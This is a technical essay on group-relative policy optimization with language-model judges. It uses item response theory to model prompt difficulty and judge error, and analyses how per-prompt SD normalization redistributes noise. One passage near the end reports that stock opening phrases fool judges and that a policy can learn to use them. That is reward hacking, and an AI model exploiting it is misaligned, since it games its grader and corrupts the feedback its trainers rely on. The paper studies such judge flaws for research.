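# Modelling prompt difficulty and judge noise in group-relative policy optimization

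## Group-relative training, model judges and item response theory

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. A grader scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader is usually a program that compares a final number with an answer key or runs tests. For medical advice, essays or research reports, no such program exists, so a second language model, called the judge, grades the answers.

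The effect of a judge's mistake can vary widely between prompts. It depends partly on how hard the prompt is for the policy and partly on how well the judge can tell good answers from bad ones on that prompt. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests, has a parameter for each of these factors.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, introduced GRPO. The method modifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO removes it and uses the average reward of the answers to the same prompt as the expected reward.

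For one prompt, the step goes like this. The policy samples G answers. The grader gives answer i a reward rᵢ, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD), which gives the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / SD(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token (word or word fragment) in the answer receives that same advantage. The update changes the policy's parameters to make tokens from answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage's size. Two mechanisms limit the update without entering the advantage itself. Clipping caps how much a single update can gain by changing any one token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model.

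*DeepSeekMath* trained its model on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers each, and raised its accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO was used with a fallible grader from the start.

Groups of eight answers are common now. If one of the eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the SD is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The passing answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38. If four pass, the mean and the SD are both 0.5, so each passing answer gets +1 and each failing answer gets −1.

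| Passes out of 8 | Mean | SD | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

(Software that computes the SD with G − 1 in place of G gives slightly smaller numbers, +2.47 and −0.35 for the lone pass.)

The grader gave the lone pass and each pass in the evenly split group the same reward, 1, but after normalization the lone pass has 2.65 times the advantage. This can be useful with a perfect grader, because a rare success on a hard prompt is worth learning from. But if all eight answers are wrong and the judge passes one by mistake, that wrong answer receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest that pass/fail rewards can produce in a group of eight.

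Without the mistake, that group would have produced no update, because when all the rewards are equal, every centred reward is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's true success rate on the prompt. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the overall figure at 44%. So a large share of groups should produce no update, and a single wrong verdict in any of them is enough to create one. Several variants of GRPO drop the division by the SD or discard the unanimous groups.

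### Why models do the grading, and how they err

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, and only 45.4% of questions across a broader mix of subjects did. The paper used a judge model that was given an expert's reference answer and output 1 or 0. The reward was either this verdict or, for a graded reward, the probability that the judge assigned to it. With the reference answer, two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects. This is encouraging, but two models can agree on the same wrong verdict, and judging is easier with a reference answer.

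When there is no reference answer, which is often the case, the judge usually works from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements that it checks one by one ("mentions the drug interaction", "cites a primary source"). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose training or data pipelines include rubric-like criteria, but warns that their developers document the practice only in part. The individual requirements can still be hard to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested frontier models on criteria for research reports and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped consistently, but each added vote helped less. Judge noise also affects the trained policy. In *Judging the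 Judges* (2026), changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed led to a meaningfully different policy.

The simplest description of a pass/fail judge uses two numbers. The true positive rate t is the probability that the judge passes a correct answer, and the false positive rate f is the probability that it passes an incorrect one.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | t | 1 − t (false fail) |
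| Incorrect answer | f (false pass) | 1 − f |

Each row adds up to 1. The difference between the two entries in the "passes" column is Youden's index:

J = t − f

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed J for medical tests that separate the sick from the healthy. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, J = 1 means a test makes no errors, J = 0 means its results carry no information, and a negative J means it is misleading. A judge that passes everything has t = f = 1, so its J is 0, the same as that of a judge that tosses a coin.

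Real judges fall short of J = 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies of graders in reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language-model judge had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails, so t = 0.838, f = 0.336 and J is about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false passes and 10.4% false fails, for a J of about 0.90. A reward model named AceMath-7B-RM, tested on partly synthetic data, had 2.0% false passes and 39.2% false fails. Its J is about 0.59, not far from the language-model judge's 0.50, so J does not show that the reward model is severe and the language-model judge is lax.

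J is still the natural first number to look at for GRPO. A correct answer receives an average reward of t and an incorrect one an average of f, so the expected gap between them is J, and subtracting the group mean from both doesn't change it. Dividing by the SD scales the gap by a factor that varies from prompt to prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO around this gap, in which the policy improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets steadily worse when J is negative. They then corrupted the test results of a three-billion-parameter language model that was learning to write Python, and improvement changed to decline at J = 0, as predicted.

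What the trainer sees is the observed pass rate m, the share of answers that the judge passes. It mixes correct answers that passed with incorrect ones that slipped through:

m = t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + J·p

On a hard prompt with p = 0.1, the language-model judge from MATH-500 passes about 39% of the answers, and only 22% of those are correct. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, 96% of the answers it passes are correct, but so are 69% of the answers it fails. Although t and f are the same for both prompts, the main problem is false passes on the hard prompt and false fails on the easy one.

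In practice, t and f also vary between prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A single pair of error rates for the whole training set would describe such a judge badly, which is the main reason to look for a model that works prompt by prompt.

### Item response theory

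Consider a class that sits a test. A pupil who gets 15 of 20 questions right may be strong, or the test may have been easy, and the raw score can't say which. IRT gives each pupil an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on one scale, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the distance between them. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest such model in 1960:

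P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty, b, has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. The chance is 0.73 one unit above b, 0.88 two units above, and 0.27 one unit below. Plotted against ability, the chance follows an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes 0.5 at b. A harder question has the same curve, shifted to the right.

In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch wrote the odds of a correct answer as the pupil's ability multiplied by the question's easiness. Taking logarithms gives the formula above. Rasch also assumed that, once ability and easiness are given, a pupil's answers to different questions are independent. Pupils who do well on one question still tend to do well on the next, but Rasch attributed this correlation to differences between pupils. It would disappear in a class where everyone had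 the same ability.

Rasch's questions differ only in difficulty. Real ones also differ in how sharply they separate pupils. A badly worded question may trip up strong and weak pupils almost alike, and its curve is then nearly flat. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out the two-parameter logistic model, which adds a discrimination a for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

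(Birnbaum's version also multiplies the exponent by a constant of 1.7, which only rescales a.) The curve still crosses 0.5 at b, where its slope is a/4. On a question of difficulty 0 with a = 2, pupils of ability 1 and −1 have chances of 0.88 and 0.12 of answering correctly. With a = 0.5, their chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so one answer is weak evidence of which pupil wrote it. The Rasch model is the special case in which every question has the same a. Both models' curves run from 0 to 1, but extensions allow other limits, such as a minimum above 0 to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

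Birnbaum found evidence that the second parameter is worth having. Using data on 3,805 people who took five tests, he compared how strongly each question correlated with the total score. If the questions had been equally sharp, sampling error would have spread those correlations by about 0.02. The actual spread was 0.09 to 0.12, so the questions did differ in sharpness.

The two models also score a test differently. Under Rasch's model, the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about a pupil's ability, so it doesn't matter which questions the pupil got right. Under Birnbaum's, the score weights each correct answer in proportion to its question's a, so an uninformative question counts for almost nothing. This suggests giving less weight to prompts with uninformative grades, but doing so needs a separate argument, because Birnbaum's weights are the right ones for measuring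 a pupil's ability and training a policy is a different task.

### From pupils to policies and judges

Researchers already fit item response models to language models, treating the language models as pupils and benchmark questions as the test. In GRPO the policy is the pupil, each prompt is a question, and the true success rate p is the height of the prompt's curve at the policy's current ability. Rasch saw little prospect of estimating one person's chance on one question directly, because people recognize a question after a few repetitions. GRPO avoids this problem because a policy can answer the same prompt eight or 64 times with no memory of its earlier attempts. However, the slope of a curve is harder to estimate than in a school, because this requires answers from pupils of different ability, and a training run has a single policy whose ability changes slowly.

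The same curve can describe the judge if answer quality replaces the pupil's ability and the curve gives the probability that the judge passes the answer. Then b is the judge's strictness and a is its sharpness. Suppose correct answers sit one unit above b and incorrect ones one unit below. The probabilities are then the same as for the two pupils. With a = 2, the judge passes correct answers at a rate of t = 0.88 and incorrect ones at f = 0.12, so J = 0.76. With a = 0.5, J falls to 0.24, and it approaches zero as the curve flattens.

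Both uses call for caution. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on a mathematics benchmark in eleven languages. Agreement between languages on how the questions rank was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings. Translation is only one kind of change, but the result suggests that a question's discrimination a depends more on circumstances than its difficulty b does. A single ability θ may also be too crude. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two language models whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at ordering adjectives, the other at logical deduction. Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model can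 represent this difference, since in both a higher θ raises the chance of success on every question.

A more basic difficulty is that the grades from one group cannot separate the prompt's difficulty from the judge's errors. Two passes out of eight could equally come from a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time, graded by a perfect judge, or from a policy that never succeeds, graded by a judge that passes a quarter of wrong answers (f = 0.25). GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of +1.73 in both cases, which is right in the first case but reinforces two wrong answers in the second.

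Training a policy this way raises two questions. The first is which schemes for weighting prompts and answers, such as SD normalization, amplify the judge's errors, and on which prompts. The second is whether estimates of difficulty and discrimination can identify the prompts that the judge grades badly, so that training can give them less weight without also neglecting prompts that are merely hard.

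## Choosing a model of prompt difficulty and judge error

The two-parameter formula produces two different curves, depending on the variable on the horizontal axis, and researchers call one of its parameters "discrimination" in both cases. Below, σ(x) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the axis is the policy's ability θ, the curve belongs to a prompt, and saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, take the place of the pupils:

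P(the policy answers correctly) = σ(a(θ − b))

This is the prompt curve. Its discrimination is how fast the success rate rises as the policy improves. The curve may be flat for a question about an obscure fact, because general progress in reasoning does little to supply that fact. The formula has no term for the judge.

If the axis is the quality q of a single answer, the answers are the pupils and the curve belongs to the judge:

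P(the judge passes the answer) = σ(a(q − b))

In this judge curve, a is the judge's sharpness and b is its strictness. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on judging search results, makes the same distinction. It treats documents as respondents and rubric criteria as items, whereas earlier IRT work on language models treated models as respondents and benchmark questions as items.

If a trainer tries to give less weight to badly judged prompts by picking those with low discrimination in a benchmark fit, the trainer will select prompts whose pass rates rise slowly as the model improves. Many of those prompts may have flawless grades. Low discrimination is still weak evidence of a bad judge, because judge errors flatten the pass rates that the trainer observes. The strength of this evidence depends on the exact form of the flattening.

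### From the pass rate to a four-parameter curve

On any one prompt, as before, the observed pass rate is

m = f + (t − f)·p = f + J·p

As p goes from 0 to 1, m changes linearly from f to t. Epidemiologists have long used this relation to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Solving it for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, p = (m − f) / J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the estimator to model judges, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that a judge reports.

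The estimator works better on large samples than on groups of eight. For the language-model judge on MATH-500 described earlier, with t = 0.838 and f = 0.336, four passes out of eight give p = 0.33, three give 0.08, and two give −0.17, which is impossible. Dividing by J doubles the sampling error along with the signal, so each extra pass moves the estimate by 0.25.

To see what happens over a whole training run, replace p with the prompt curve:

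m(θ) = f + (t − f)·σ(a(θ − b))

This is the four-parameter logistic model, which Barton and Lord set out in 1981. In school testing, its lower limit allows for lucky guesses and its upper limit for careless slips by strong pupils. Here the lower limit is the judge's false positive rate and the upper limit is its true positive rate. No published paper appears to equate them explicitly, but the result follows from the substitution above if t and f stay constant while the policy improves.

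The nearest precedent is *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which fitted the four-parameter model to the responses of 114 language models on seven benchmarks to find wrong answer keys. If even the strongest models rarely match the key, the fitted upper limit is low, and the key may be wrong. An answer key is a kind of judge, so a low upper limit corresponds to a low t. The paper's most accurate indicator compared two fits for each question, one with the upper limit forced to 1 and one with it forced to 0. In the second fit, the curve falls as ability rises, as it does for a judge with a negative J. Of the 200 questions for which the falling curve had the greatest advantage in fit, 95% had wrong keys according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' judgments.

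We can see the effect of the lower limit on a hard prompt (b = 2, a = 1) by comparing a perfect judge with one that passes every correct answer but also 10% of the incorrect ones (t = 1, f = 0.1).

| Policy ability θ | Pass rate, perfect judge | Pass rate, f = 0.1 | Share of those passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 9% |
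| 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1% |

Under the perfect judge, the curve stays near zero on the left, starts to rise around θ = 0 and levels off near 1. Under the faulty judge, the curve has a floor of 0.1 on the left and merges with the first curve on the right. For a policy at θ = −2, the perfect judge passes at least one answer in about 14% of groups of eight, and the faulty judge does so in 63%.

The floor also distorts estimates of difficulty. Suppose a trainer ignores it, assumes a = 1 and estimates b from the observed pass rate. For a prompt whose true difficulty is b = 2, the estimate is 1.8 when θ = 2, but about 0, the difficulty of an average prompt, when θ = −2. A plain two-parameter fit therefore understates difficulty most for the prompts that the policy cannot yet solve.

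At θ = b, the observed curve has a slope of J·a/4, so a prompt with a = 2 and J = 0.5 has the same slope there as one with a = 1 and a perfect judge. Only the curves' upper and lower limits distinguish the two cases, and observing both limits requires some checkpoints that almost never succeed on the prompt and others that almost always do. Guessing can also affect the lower limit. If the policy can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly with probability g, that limit rises from f to f + J·g, which is 0.325 for four options and the judge in the table.

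### How much one verdict reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely a response locates the respondent on the horizontal axis. For a pass/fail item with curve P(θ), it is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the response:

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / (P(θ)·(1 − P(θ)))

The two-parameter curve has slope a·P·(1 − P), so each response provides information I = a²·P·(1 − P) about θ. This is largest at θ = b, where it equals a²/4, and doubling the value of a quadruples that maximum. Information adds across independent responses, so an estimate of θ from n of them has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n·I). With a = 1 and a policy whose ability θ equals the prompt's difficulty b, sixteen responses provide 16 × 0.25 = 4 units of information, which gives a standard error of about 0.5.

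Judge errors enter through the limits. Writing s for σ(a(θ − b)), the four-parameter curve has information

I(θ) = a²·J²·s²·(1 − s)² / (m·(1 − m))

On the hard prompt in the table, the 10% false-pass rate lowers the information only slightly at θ = 2, from 0.25 to 0.20, but by a factor of seven at θ = −2, from 0.0177 to 0.0025. The slope hardly changes at θ = −2, but the false passes add a lot of variance to a verdict that would otherwise almost always be a fail.

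On the judge curve, the same formula measures what a verdict reveals about one answer's quality. With a = 2 and b = 0, a borderline answer yields 1 unit of information, and an answer two units above the bar yields 0.07. A pass/fail judge therefore separates answers well only near its own bar. (For rubrics, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the expected information of each ungraded criterion to save on judging.)

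Because the information grows with a², any ranking of prompts by information depends heavily on the estimates of a. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model and the two-parameter model to select the more informative half of a mathematics benchmark. The two models' selections had a typical overlap of 0.40, on a scale where random halves score 0.33 and identical ones 1. This agreement is poor for two fits to the same data, which is a reason to distrust information rankings when the estimates of a are unreliable.

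### Scores on a scale

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail. The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends the judge curve to this case with one threshold for each step up the scale:

P(score ≥ k) = σ(a(q − b_k)), for k = 2, …, K, with b_2 < b_3 < … < b_K

The probability of a score of exactly k is P(score ≥ k) − P(score ≥ k + 1). With two possible scores, there is one threshold and the model reduces to the two-parameter curve.

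Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the formula from a simple model of how the judge scores an answer. The judge's impression of an answer of quality q is Z = q + e, where e is noise from a logistic distribution with scale 1/a. The judge reports the score whose band contains Z, and the thresholds b_k are the edges of the bands. The probability that Z exceeds b_k is then σ(a(q − b_k)). In this derivation, higher discrimination a means less noise, since e has variance π²/(3a²).

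For example, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a judge with a = 2 gives an answer of middling quality (q = 0) a 3 with probability 0.46, a 2 or a 4 with probability 0.22 each, and a 1 or a 5 with probability 0.05 each. A judge with a = 0.5 gives the same answer a 1 or a 5 with probability 0.32 each, and each of the three middle scores with probability about 0.12. The second judge's scores span the whole scale and look confident, but they carry very little information about quality.

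The scale of quality is arbitrary, because multiplying every q and b by 2 and halving a leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues fix the scale by giving q a standard normal distribution. If a GRPO trainer instead standardizes quality separately for each prompt, the fitted discrimination a is the judge's sharpness multiplied by the spread of quality among that prompt's answers. With eight nearly identical answers, a will be low even if the judge is sharp. This product is arguably what matters for GRPO, which only compares answers within a group, but a low value could come from either the judge or the similarity of the answers. Comparing judge sharpness across prompts requires a common scale, which *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* obtains by applying shared criteria to the documents for different queries.

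### Which judge faults cancel inside a group

Suppose the judge scores answer i as

rᵢ = c + s·(qᵢ + eᵢ)

where c is its general leniency or severity, s is how far it stretches or squeezes the scale, and eᵢ is noise. Subtracting the group mean removes c. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes s. Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A judge that is two points harsher, scoring them 0, 2, 4 and 6, produces the same advantages, and so does one that bunches them together at 4, 5, 6 and 7. (Variants of GRPO that skip the division remove c but keep s.)

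Only the size of the noise relative to the real differences in quality remains. The signal share measures this as the variance of q divided by the variance of q + e. For quality with a variance of 1 and the logistic noise above, the signal share before rounding is 0.55 when a = 2 and 0.07 when a = 0.5.

Published values of a need care because not every model defines a as inverse noise. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a judge's log-odds for preferring one of two candidates equal a·q + b plus noise with its own standard deviation. If those log-odds served as rewards, subtracting the group mean would remove b, and a would matter only relative to the noise's standard deviation. A judge with a larger a would therefore be no better if its noise were proportionally larger.

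Replacing each reward r with (r − f)/J makes the reward correct on average, but it only shifts and rescales the rewards, so normalization undoes it by the same algebra. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why the published corrections for noisy rewards act after normalization.

A judge's severity cancels only if it shifts every score in the group by the same amount, which it does not do with pass/fail verdicts. Given eight answers, a strict judge may pass only the best, which then gets an advantage of +2.65 while the rest get −0.38. A lenient judge may fail only the worst, which then gets −2.65 while the rest get +0.38. Neither judge has misranked any answers, but the training signals are very different. Scores near the end of a numeric scale have a milder form of this problem, because a generous judge cannot go above the maximum of 5.

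Severity also does not cancel when it depends on a feature of the answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which adds further influences on the score to Rasch's formula. In a numerical reward, subtracting the group mean removes any additive influence that is the same for the whole group, such as the judge's identity or the prompt's topic, but it does not remove a preference for long answers, because the answers differ in length.

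### Graders as respondents

One 2026 study reverses the roles of the judge curve. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, treated 17 open-weight language models as the respondents and students' answers to science questions as the items. Each model read a question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct but incomplete". A response counted as a success if the label matched the expert's. The fitted model was

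P(grader i labels answer j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − b_j + u)

Here θ is a model's skill at grading and b is how hard a student's answer is to grade. The term u lets a grader be better or worse than usual on all the answers to one question. The researchers left out discrimination because it would have added another parameter for every student answer.

They first checked the estimates on data simulated from the fitted model, where the recovered grading skills correlated with the true ones at above 0.99 and the difficulties at about 0.90. They then split the graders in the real data into two random halves, and the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.79. How hard an answer is to grade therefore seems to depend partly on the answer itself and not just on the grader. Answers that differed in meaning from the reference tended to be harder to grade, but no single feature correlated with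 difficulty much above 0.3, and length hardly mattered.

Accuracy fell steeply with difficulty. On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B chose the right label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Some of this fall is inevitable because difficulty was estimated from the same graders' mistakes. The differences between graders are more informative. Graders whose accuracy fell more steeply in one dataset also tended to show a steeper fall in the other (correlation 0.84). On hard answers, graders increasingly chose "partially correct but incomplete", and they often labelled partially correct answers "correct".

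The study is good evidence that a judge's error rate varies from answer to answer, but it also gives reason to be cautious about using grading difficulty as a weight in GRPO. The model predicts whether a grader is right, that is, whether the grader passes a correct answer or fails an incorrect one. A high b_j therefore does not show whether the likely mistake is a false pass or a false fail, and the two push the policy in opposite directions. Estimating b_j also requires expert labels, which a training run without reference answers does not have.

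### Where the assumptions break down

The accuracy of an IRT estimate depends on how well the model's assumptions hold. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists assumptions about the number of latent dimensions, the independence of responses given ability, the fit of each item, and whether items behave alike for different groups of respondents.

A single ability dimension is often not enough. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone. Apparent ability can also reflect a tendency to give certain answers. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each language model gained from doing better on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "B". Two models had totals within 14 correct answers of each other on 5,761 questions, but excluding this effect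 moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

For judges, q may not be the quality that people care about. Choi and colleagues estimated q from a judge's scores under four slightly different wordings of its instructions, so their q is whatever the four sets of scores have in common. For summaries, q rose steadily with human ratings. For edited images, q sometimes levelled off or fell as human ratings rose, and the correlation between judge and human scores was close to zero, although the judges' estimates were statistically very reliable. A judge can therefore have a steep curve because it is consistent, even if it is inaccurate.

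Whether errors are independent is harder to assess. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and graded them with rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units written as text and about 0.69 for answers containing square roots.

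As Xin points out, this does not refute independence given the prompt. For example, a checker might never err on half the prompts and err at random half the time on the others. Its errors would be independent within every prompt, but pooling all the prompts would give a correlation of 0.33. Separate error rates for each prompt would account for this kind of correlation, but not for one that arises when several answers to the same prompt share a format that the checker misreads. Xin's data do not distinguish between the two causes, and model judges may behave differently from rule-based checkers.

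Repeated verdicts on one answer raise the same issue, since a judge that misjudges an answer once is likely to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models this correlation explicitly. It also reports that one small model passed 78.6% of incorrect answers and failed 12.2% of correct ones, so its J was positive, at 0.09. A majority vote over many independent verdicts from such a judge would pass nearly every answer, correct or incorrect, and J would shrink towards zero.

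The weakest assumption is that t and f do not depend on the answer. The line m = f + J·p holds for any one batch of answers if t and f are that batch's averages, but those averages change with the mix of answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols or stock opening phrases led a Llama-3-70B judge to pass incorrect responses 80.6% of the time on average. Suppose a judge passes ordinary wrong answers at a rate of 0.1 and wrong answers with such an opening at 0.8. Then f is 0.107 when 1% of the wrong answers have the opening, and rises to 0.45 once the policy has learned to use it in half of them.

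A policy can have this effect without a trick. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifier models with 15 models that wrote the answers. The verifiers recognized correct answers well almost regardless of which model wrote them, but caught fewer mistakes by stronger writers, whose errors were less obvious. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the writer got stronger. The judge curve can represent this without any change in the judge. With a = 2 and b = 0, wrong answers at q = −1 pass 12% of the time, and more plausible ones at q = −0.25 pass 38% of the time.

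The four-parameter curve has a fixed floor, so it cannot account for changes in f, the rate at which the judge passes wrong answers. If f rises during training, the observed pass rate rises even when the policy solves no more problems than before, and the fitted estimate of the policy's ability rises too. Preventing this requires re-estimating f from the current policy's wrong answers.

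## How SD normalization changes the force of judge errors

A judge's error rates may drift over a training run, but they hardly change within a single update. With t and f fixed for each prompt, we can calculate how much of an update comes from real differences between answers and how much from the judge's mistakes.

### Splitting the reward variance

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An answer's average reward (t or f) is then f + J·c, and an individual verdict differs from this average by an error e:

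r = f + J·c + e

With t = 0.9, for example, a correct answer has e = +0.1 if it passes and e = −0.9 if it fails. The error averages zero among the correct answers and also among the incorrect ones, so it has no correlation with c, and the variances of the two parts add up. A pass/fail reward with pass rate m has variance m(1 − m), so

m(1 − m) = J²·p(1 − p) + p·t(1 − t) + (1 − p)·f(1 − f)

The first term is the signal, the variance that comes from some answers being correct and others not. The other two terms are noise from false fails and false passes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues derive the same identity in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026). The signal share is the first term divided by the total.

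Here is the split for a fairly good judge, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

| True success rate p | Pass rate m | Signal | Noise | Signal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The noise is the same in every row because this judge errs equally often on correct and incorrect answers. The signal shrinks on harder prompts because they have fewer correct answers to distinguish from the incorrect ones. The signal share is symmetric around p = 0.5, so an easy prompt with p = 0.95 has the same share as a hard one with p = 0.05.

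A weaker judge has a low signal share even on prompts of medium difficulty. For the language-model judge on MATH-500 described earlier (t = 0.838, f = 0.336), the signal share is 0.26 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.05.

### Normalization moves influence between prompts

SD normalization multiplies all the advantages on a prompt by the same constant, k = 1/√(m(1 − m)). This multiplies both the signal variance and the noise variance by k², so the signal share stays the same. Normalization therefore changes only how much the prompt counts relative to the others in the batch, not how noisy its update is relative to its own signal.

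| p | Signal, no division | Noise, no division | Signal, with division | Noise, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In a batch of these three prompts, the medium-difficulty prompt contributes 54% of the total variance without dividing by the SD, and the hardest contributes 21%. With the division, each prompt contributes a third. The batch's signal share falls from 0.42 to 0.32, although no individual prompt's signal share changes.

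Dividing every prompt's rewards by one common SD would not have this effect, because it leaves the prompts' relative influence unchanged and acts much like a change in the learning rate. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this batch-wide SD with other options and defends per-prompt division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt.

The tables make the simplifying assumption that gradients are similar in size across prompts. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. If some prompts have larger gradients, they count for more than the variances suggest.

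Dividing by the SD gives more influence to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. This is harmful when the judge is about equally accurate on all prompts, because those prompts then have the lowest signal shares. The division can help when the judge's accuracy varies between prompts. If the judge passes answers to some prompts at random half the time, the reward on those prompts has its largest possible variance, so the division shrinks their advantages relative to those on other prompts.

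A measured example comes close to this. El Mansouri and colleagues tested a reward model for code, RM-Mistral-7B, partly by inserting bugs into correct programs. It passed 76.7% of the correct programs and 53% of the incorrect ones. On a programming problem with p = 0.05, its verdicts would have a variance of 0.25 and a signal share of 0.01. Suppose the batch also contains a mathematics problem with p = 0.1 and a perfect checker, whose variance of 0.09 is all signal. The signal share of the batch is then 0.27 without SD normalization and 0.51 with it.

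### Two meanings of "amplify"

Judge errors make the expected gradient smaller, so in that sense they amplify nothing. With a perfect judge, and treating the prompt's mean and SD as known, an answer's advantage is (c − p) / √(p(1 − p)). With an imperfect judge, the answer's average reward is f + J·c and the prompt's mean reward is f + J·p. The average advantage is therefore J·(c − p) / √(m(1 − m)). Dividing this by the perfect judge's advantage gives the attenuation factor:

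α = J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(m(1 − m))

The factor is the same for correct and incorrect answers. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they shrink the expected gradient by a factor of α without changing its direction. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this and also show that the factor is J without the SD division.

Comparing the formula with the variance split shows that α² equals the signal's share of the variance. For the three prompts, α is 0.80, 0.50 and 0.26, while the factor without dividing by the SD is 0.80 on all of them. Dividing by the SD sets each prompt's total variance to 1, so the noise variance is 1 − α². As α falls, the expected gradient therefore gets weaker and the update gets noisier. People who call judge errors "amplified" usually mean this growing share of noise.

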